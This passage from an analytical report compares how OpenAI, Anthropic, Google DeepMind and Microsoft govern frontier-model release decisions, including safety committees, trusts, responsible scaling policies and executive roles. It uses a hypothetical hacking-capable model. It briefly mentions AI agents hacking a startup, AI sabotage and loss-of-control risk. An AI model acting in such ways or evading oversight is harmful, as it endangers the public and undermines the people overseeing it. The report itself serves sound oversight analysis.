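Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance different interests, but the memorandum removes that requirement for safety and security decisions at OpenAI. For those decisions, the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. If M's filters came before such a board, it could not count the revenue lost by waiting until July as a reason to launch in June.

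A director could still argue for a June launch on other grounds. She might say that M will help hospitals find flaws in their networks, or that the company needs the income to pay for safety research. The mission is broad enough to support the first argument and perhaps the second. The rule removes one reason for launching early and may force directors to give reasons that outsiders can question, but a board determined to launch could usually find such reasons.

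The rule's wording also leaves a gap where most release decisions are made. It covers the company's board and the members of the SSC, but does not mention a chief executive who approves a launch as a manager under the Preparedness Framework. Altman must put the mission first when he votes on a safety issue as a director, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether he must also do so when he acts as chief executive.

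The memorandum gives the SSC's chair, Kolter, strong access to information. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and any additional material they get on safety and security. This helps ensure that the safety committee learns of any danger the business directors know about. It helps less when managers have told nobody on the board, which Helen Toner says happened with ChatGPT.

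Another clause could fill that gap. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could in principle use this right to borrow engineers to repeat M's tests. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a grantmaking organization and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

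Taylor was answering a question about safety research. An overseer doesn't need its own research laboratory, but it does need someone to read the reports. The SSC's members have other jobs, and OpenAI releases models often. Without its own staff, the committee probably has to rely on the summaries it receives, even if it has a broad right to demand more.

The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general consent in writing, but some of its protections are easier to undo. The Foundation controls the company's board through a special class of shares, and it can appoint directors only while it holds those shares. The Foundation's own board can decide to give the shares up. The Foundation must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change that materially weakens them.

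The SSC has less procedural protection. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period and does not require the attorney general's approval. The same paragraph contains a promise that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The state could argue that this promise rules out abolishing the power, and OpenAI could reply that requiring notice of changes implies they are allowed. The agreement sends such disputes to a court in San Francisco.

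### How independent the members are

The memorandum bars only one member of the SSC, the chair, from the company's board, and it does not require the others to be independent. By contrast, the company's committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations must consist solely of independent directors.

The memorandum therefore does not prevent the Foundation's board from putting Altman back on the SSC as an ordinary member. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might include this one. The September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers might also limit who can be a member, but OpenAI has not published it. Based on the public texts, the board chose in 2024 to exclude the chief executive and could reverse that choice.

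Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC was therefore responsible for both running the business and checking it. These directors must take annual training on their duties to each board, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

A director who sits on both the company's board and the SSC can ask better questions when the SSC reviews M, because he has already heard the head of product explain why it must launch in June. As a board member, he also has the authority to demand answers. But he may have approved the sales forecast that depends on a June launch, and the mission-only rule requires him to disregard that forecast when he acts for the SSC.

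David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and their appointments show that expertise can come with commercial ties. Vince runs the bank BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so he has years of experience with the kind of oversight that AI companies are still developing. Not For Private Gain points out that both men also run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. A customer might want M sooner or might want it safer, but either way he has an interest in the product that Kolter does not have.

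The Foundation itself has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that it held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the value at close to $200 billion. The directors cannot keep this money, but they decide how to spend it on medical research and other causes, and a long delay to a major model could leave them with less to give. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the mission-only rule should exclude its gains from a safety decision, as it does other stockholders' gains, but the directors may not be able to ignore a sum that large.

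In September 2026, Paul Christiano became the second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board. Both states had demanded a second such director within a year of the restructuring. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, and Christiano was not one when the state signed it. But Delaware's summary requires only two such directors, and he and Kolter make two. If the three other members from 2024 are all still on the SSC, Kolter and Christiano would need one more vote to stop M at a full meeting.

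Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He left long enough ago to pass the stock exchange's three-year test for former employees, although the exchange's rules don't apply to the Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over three years, and said the number was his own belief rather than the output of a model. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

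He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The recusal applies only to his government work, so he can still vote on the SSC. It keeps an OpenAI director from influencing how the government tests OpenAI or its rivals.

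The announcement contains no recusal in the other direction, which is understandable because a safety committee has little use for an expert who steps aside whenever a model comes up. But his government employer may have its own views on how quickly American companies should release their models, and he depends on it for his salary, so he is not free of outside pressure. That pressure differs from the pressure on M's chief executive, and it could push toward either an earlier or a later launch.

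### Rewriting the rules while a model waits

OpenAI's executives have a larger role in adopting the safety rules than in halting a release. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then decides through the usual process. OpenAI had announced in 2024 that the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches, but the 2025 text has no step at which the committee approves a change. The "effective approval right" in the memorandum may have restored that step, if rewriting the framework counts as a company action on safety.

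On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Hugging Face attack had exposed weaknesses in its testing, and Astra was approaching the "Critical" threshold. The planned changes include stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier work on alignment and security, and tougher safeguards when the company scales up the later stages of training, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

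Some teams had to stop work until they met the new standards. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the wait would last "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A management team that cared only about launch dates would not have chosen these measures. But the reported changes affect how OpenAI tests and guards its models, not who appoints the SAG, who decides on a release, or who approves the framework.

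The new version seems to have been slow to appear. In September, Not For Private Gain noted that the April 2025 text was still in place and did not reflect the split between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI used the old thresholds when it rated Astra "Critical". On November 18 it published an explanation of its safeguards at each stage of a model's life. The next day, Stokel-Walker still described the 2025 decision process.

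Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had to work out safeguards for the "Critical" level after Astra had already reached it, while the company was preparing to release the model. The 2025 framework had no safeguards for that level, so OpenAI had expected to update it before any model got there.

One of the better reasons for letting executives help adopt safety rules is that they usually vote before they have a particular model to defend. That reason no longer applies when a finished model is waiting. If M's developer has to decide in May what counts as an adequate filter, the chief executive knows that a standard of 95% would let M launch on June 1 and a standard of 98% would not. Approving the rule is then almost the same decision as approving the launch, so the case for having an outside committee approve the rule is nearly as strong as the case for having it approve the launch.

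One argument for letting a company revise its safety rules after an attack is that it is learning from the attack. Nobody knew in April 2025 exactly what a model like Astra would be able to do, and safeguards written then might have been useless. The SSC could allow for such revisions by letting managers draft the new standard and then voting on it without them, but OpenAI's public texts do not make clear whether it does.

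OpenAI has a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to show compliance with California and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain complains that the newer document omits the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards and the commitment to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level. The SAG's role therefore depends on the older document, which is easier to ignore than the one California can penalize OpenAI for breaking.

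### The staff who supply the evidence

The SAG and the SSC both judge reports that other people write. The framework does not require any particular team to write them, so OpenAI's leadership can reorganize the testers without changing any rule or notifying the SSC.

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times. In 2024 it restructured its research, safety and policy teams, with the stated aim of closer collaboration. Early in 2026 it disbanded a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission internally, moved its members elsewhere and made its leader "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin,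 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, since a team can lose people but keep its name, or get a new boss without losing people. That month, days before the attack on Hugging Face, the head of safety systems also announced that he was leaving. Not For Private Gain cites his departure and wider turnover among safety staff among the warning signs about the company's oversight. Turnover alone is weak evidence, since people leave AI companies for many reasons, including well-paid offers from rivals.

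The reporting line may matter more than the team's name. Glaese's title covers both research and safety. OpenAI wants to build safeguards earlier in development, and putting both under one executive helps because researchers are more likely to do that if their own manager asks for it. But the same manager may also be responsible for both finishing a model and running the tests that could delay it, an overlap that the Three Lines Model is meant to prevent.

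For M, the head of testing would report to the person whose schedule she could delay. She might still write an honest Capabilities Report. But if her manager asks her to describe the three hints as "minor assistance", neither the SAG nor the SSC will see the earlier draft. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised the SSC "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which would give members a chance to ask her about it. The announcement did not specify who chooses the representatives or whether their managers may attend.

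## How Anthropic pairs executive rule-making with a trust that appoints directors

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the company's safety framework, while OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves that decision to the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a launch, but Anthropic's framework gives no outside committee that power. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose members own no shares in the company, to choose most of the directors.

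Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and amended it four times over the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees can object but cannot block them. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a weaker rule when it is already in force.

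Amodei is also a director, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board. The policy does not require either of them to abstain when the board votes on a change he proposed. It also has no procedure for directors or trustees to propose a change themselves, so on paper a stricter rule has to start with the people who apply it. The directors or trustees could still ask Amodei to draft one, and the board could replace him if he refused.

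Suppose M belonged to Anthropic. Its hacking ability would not cross any of the policy's thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic could still assess the hacking risk, because the policy's list of threats is a minimum. But suppose M could also help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, a threat that is on the list, and its filters missed 4% of those requests too.

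Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on such dangers every three to six months. The company's specialists draft the assessment and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the colleagues' comments to the board and the trust.

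If Anthropic published its last report in April and has a new model ready on June 1, it doesn't have to wait for the next report to launch, but the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the deployment. Anthropic also has to publish an analysis of the model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The policy does not require anyone to ask the board or the trust before the launch, although the trustees get regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.

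The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. M's chief executive might want to launch in June, for example, while the RSO wants to wait until July. The RSO has a veto if both have to agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails. Even with a veto, the RSO would still be an employee who also interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it.

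### When the trustees have to approve a report

The board and the trust have a larger role when Anthropic justifies a risk by pointing to its competitors. The chief executive might argue that a rival will launch an equally dangerous model in July anyway, so releasing M in June adds little danger. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

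This is the closest the trustees come to ruling on a model, but they approve a report rather than the launch itself. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw a model already in use if they rejected the report, or who judges whether the argument about rivals played a "major" role. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the vote could base her argument on the filters and mention the rival only briefly.

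Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can read nearly everything that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. This could help overseers who would otherwise see only what managers wrote, as M's three outside directors did. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold back a model during the review.

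| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | Propose it | Approves it | Gives its views |
| Accept an ordinary Risk Report | Approve it | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Accept a Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Approve it | Must also approve it | Must also approve it |
| Choose external reviewers | No separate role in the policy | Gives its views | Must approve the choice |

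### How employees can report a breach

M's head of testing might believe that a colleague left the worst results out of the Risk Report. At Anthropic she could report this, anonymously or under her own name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If her complaint were about the RSO, at least one recipient would have to be a director. The policy has no matching rule for a complaint about the chief executive.

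Anthropic must tell the board about all such reports every quarter. If an investigation confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. The policy also forbids retaliation against the employee and any contract that would stop her from raising safety concerns in public. In February, Anthropic (2026) expanded the reporting channels in a separate document that details the procedure, and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something is a violation.

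These rules work only if employees know enough to notice a problem. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

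### Who could drop the pledge to pause

In the first RSP, published in 2023, Anthropic made a stronger promise than in the current one. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the last before the rewrite, also said that if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the safeguards were ready.

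Version 3 contains narrower promises. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and they require Anthropic to delay such a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
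- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

Neither promise would delay M, whose abilities are in hacking and biology. Even if M could automate AI research, the promises wouldn't delay it, because a rival is about to launch and nobody knows how good the rival's safeguards are. Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still choose to pause in other cases.

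Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is a reason to doubt that a unilateral pause would always help, but it does not justify giving executives the main role in withdrawing the promise, since they would lose more from a pause than almost anyone.

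Under the current rules, the chief executive and the RSO could propose dropping such a pledge, and the board could approve the change after consulting the trust. Anthropic describes its governance commitments in version 3 as similar to those in the previous policy, so the process in February was probably the same. The trustees cannot veto such a change, and their influence comes from choosing most of the directors who vote on it.

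Anthropic's earliest policy had the board approve the tests for dangerous abilities in advance, but the company dropped this requirement in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Version 3 introduced the Risk Reports and the requirement that the board and the trust approve some of them. The trust received its powers over external review two months later. These changes give the trustees more influence over how Anthropic assesses risk, but the company now promises less about what it will do if the risk is high.

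Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. A July 2026 amendment specified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much.

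Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not evidence of that. This may well be the better definition. But when a model crosses the threshold, the promises about competitors take effect, and external review becomes compulsory if Anthropic redacts important parts of the Risk Report. Because the executives propose the definition, they influence when those duties begin.

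### How the trust gets its members and its power

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough. The law permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it or give them an incentive to consider it. Anthropic created the trust to add both. A trustee with no shares has no financial stake in when a model launches, and a director who ignores the public may lose her seat.

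The trust could at first choose one of five directors, and later two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It can now appoint and remove four of seven through a special class of shares that carries no right to the company's profits. If those four directors vote together, they can pass or defeat a change to the RSP by simple majority.

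The trustees also advise the board and management on AI's risks, and they get advance notice of certain major board actions. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they thought M should wait until July, they could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace some directors and hope the new ones stopped the launch in time, a drastic way to get one more month of work on the filters. The threat of removal could still influence directors long before the trustees removed anyone.

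Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company can influence the choice but doesn't make it. Management had more influence at the start, because the founders were involved in selecting the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to oversee such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

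At least two of the original trustees resigned early. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical discussion on the forum LessWrong, records that Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees, not the company, were responsible for electing replacements.

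The recent appointees are prominent people from outside the AI industry, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health.

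The trust's terms are hard to change because several parties have to agree, but the trustees are not always among them. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and critics complained that Anthropic had not disclosed the conditions for doing so. After the company published its prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

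### What the prospectus gives the founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, describes a second source of control alongside the trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

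Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains, and Amodei cannot direct it alone. If the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus. The first draft had no founder share; Anthropic added it later, with no expiry date.

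All seven founders work at Anthropic, and several run parts of its research or computing. So a group made up largely of operating executives has more votes on general matters than all the other stockholders combined. Those votes let them choose three of the directors who would vote on a change to M's safety rules, but do not give them a vote on launching M.

Anthropic justifies the founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Their control could help safety if investors wanted model M released by June and the founders wanted to wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the prospectus warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. But the same votes would also protect the founders if they wanted to rush the release.

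Anthropic's founders have a lot of money at stake. After the offering, each owns about 3.2% of the main class of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, in a company that expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces their personal gain from an early launch, but they may also care how much their charities receive.

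A few holders have so much of the voting power that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from needing a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An operating executive therefore helps select candidates for the board that oversees her and her brother. The trust limits this influence because it can elect a majority of the board whatever the committee prefers.

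The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the company keeps its managers off this committee, as OpenAI does with the SSC.

Directors, unlike trustees, can own shares. Financial Express describes a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell and reports that a charitable fund set up by the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million. Hastings could not keep the fund's gains, but Liddell could keep his. A $3 million holding would not normally make a director dependent on management, but it would give a member of the safety committee a small personal interest in the success of a model like M.

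The prospectus does not clearly identify who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker. Frazier told him he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The clearest public rule is in the RSP, which gives the decision to the chief executive and the RSO. Delaware law puts the board above both, and the directors could presumably order a delay. But this general power over managers does not require M to pass the board, the safety and risk committee or the trust before launch.

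The Standard reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the trust's shares, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

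### Whether the trust is a real check

Some critics doubted from the beginning that the trust would restrain anyone. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a LessWrong discussion, thought the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss a chief executive for the public's sake, even at great cost to stockholders, and win in court if it had used a reasonable process. The commenter still didn't expect the trust to be a meaningful check in practice. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss a chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days.

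Mowshowitz thinks the trustees' expertise makes the trust look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic answers that trustees need a range of backgrounds because AI will affect global health, international security and democratic institutions as well as technology. That is a sensible way to pick people who will choose directors, but it is less suitable for picking people who will approve a Risk Report, where someone has to notice that M's practice networks had no security staff. The trustees can now hire the missing expertise through an external review, but they have to know when to ask for one.

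Another criticism is that Anthropic's executives write the rules they have to follow. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the 2026 rewrite of those rules among reasons to doubt the company, because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with a list of his own, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology requests very strictly, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

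Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot. Amodei conceded that a skeptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Anthropic's own management made the choices, so they are good evidence that its present executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that the trust could make a less careful successor do the same.

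## Safety decisions run by management at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI leave safety decisions about their models to managers. None of the four has announced a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, or like the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board. Managers write the safety framework, judge the test results and approve the launch, and the parent company's board supervises them only loosely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including these four.

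At the larger companies, boards divide their time between AI and many other subjects. Google's parent, Alphabet, also runs a search engine, an advertising business and self-driving taxis. In Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement*, an annual document for shareholders, board chair John Hennessy wrote that directors work closely with management to oversee strategy and long-term investments. Directors overseeing the company at that level might hear about a model like M only if a manager thought the launch was important enough to mention.

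On the other hand, a company of Alphabet's size can afford to wait. Delaying M for a month might cost a start-up its next round of funding, but it would barely affect Alphabet's finances. The manager in charge of M, however, would still have to keep a promise to customers and compete with a rival launching in July.

### Google DeepMind's councils and launch forum

Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's Gemini models, used to name the bodies that applied its safety framework. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the plan for handling any model that came close to a danger threshold. It gave three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most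 intellectual work.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was carrying out the framework.

Executives ran both DeepMind safety councils. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that predates a reorganization in August 2026, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council together. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Having the heads of operations and safety reviews chair a council together should give it a lot of practical knowledge. But the framework had no rule for what would happen if Ibrahim wanted to launch a model and King wanted to wait.

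The framework no longer names the councils. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, allows the general release of a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. It does not identify that function, its members, its chair, its voting rules or anyone who can reverse its decision. Its three-sentence section on governance states that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures".

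A GovAI staff member criticizes that section in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The staff member considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because Google now starts managing some dangers before they become severe.

Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, states that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, but does not list the forum's members. Applications built on the models go through other reviews. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council could include directors from outside management, but it only makes recommendations, on long-term subjects such as spreading AI's benefits and agreeing on international standards.

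It is also unclear who has the power to adopt Google's rules. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version. Those bodies could include Alphabet's board or consist entirely of managers. The framework requires them to review the changes but does not specify that they must approve them.

### How M would fare at Google

If M belonged to Google, specialists would test it against a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for the point at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. For hacking, a model reaches that level when it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough that Google expects additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold to give its staff time to prepare.

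If M reached the level, engineers would write a safety case, an argument that their safeguards had reduced the danger to an acceptable level. The governance function would then decide whether the argument was good enough. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". The function can consider how well the filters work, how many people will get access, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other companies' public models can already do.

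Comparing M with other models could greatly affect its launch date. In June, the rival's model is not yet public, so it does not help the case for launching. By August, Google could make a marginal risk argument, because the rival's model is now public and offers the same help with weaker filters. Anthropic's board and trust would have to approve a report that relied heavily on that argument, but Google's framework lets the same unnamed function accept it alone.

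Some uses of M would get a lighter review or none. Google reviews safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company, so employees could start using M without that review, though high-risk internal uses would need approval if M could speed up AI research. Google can also skip the full capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. There is a good reason for this exception, since early testers may well find flaws in the filters, but it gives managers another decision to make on their own.

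Google argues that it needs this much discretion because nobody can anticipate every safeguard a future model will need. The framework therefore leaves some measures open until a model reaches a threshold, when specialists know more about the threat, and it aims to balance safety with innovation. This is a better argument for letting experts choose the safeguards than for letting managers alone decide how much risk is acceptable. In the 2025 version, Google said it might pause deployment or further development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.1 drops that sentence but still forbids releases that carry unacceptable risk.

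Google says that before releasing Gemini 3, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. It then published its reasons for judging the model safe. Outside testers like these could point out weaknesses in M's tests, but they would have no vote in the launch forum.

### Moving the safety reviewers to global affairs

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run Google DeepMind, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist so that he could concentrate on shaping AGI, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The announcement also included a need to "accelerate all this work". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

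Later that month, news emerged that Google would move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and get worse at spotting dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the team assesses whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, among other risks. King gave assurances about the team's access and resources.

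The move could make the reviewers more independent in one respect, because they no longer work for the division that wants to ship the next Gemini. The Three Lines Model calls for that kind of separation. But global affairs has to persuade governments that Google handles AI responsibly, so it could also be unhappy with a finding that M is dangerous. The reviewers may also hear about problems later because they are now further from the engineers. The effect on M would depend on whether the reviewers could still read the raw test logs and take a disagreement to someone senior to both divisions.

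### Google's earlier attempts at outside oversight

Google and DeepMind have tried several times to give outsiders a role. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology, but it never published a list of members. In 2016, DeepMind invited a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel published annual reports, but it ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

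In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

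DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have made the division more independent of Google. Those talks ended in 2021 without an agreement.

The 2019 council is weak evidence against outside oversight of model releases, because it would only have given advice and the dispute was about who belonged on it. It never had the chance to delay a product or to show that its members didn't understand the technology. The dispute shows that a company needs a defensible way of choosing outsiders before it announces their names. The health panel is more informative, because it operated for about two years and published criticism of the company that had appointed it, though a reorganization was still enough to end it.

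### Microsoft's executive officers and responsible AI office

Microsoft identifies its decision-makers more clearly than Google does. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on deploying a model with such abilities. Staff send them the test results and a recommendation, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or lower and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

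The chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Natasha Crampton has held that post and led the Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide policy and reviews especially sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, have together led the Responsible AI Council, which is above the office. The board of directors supervises the program through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

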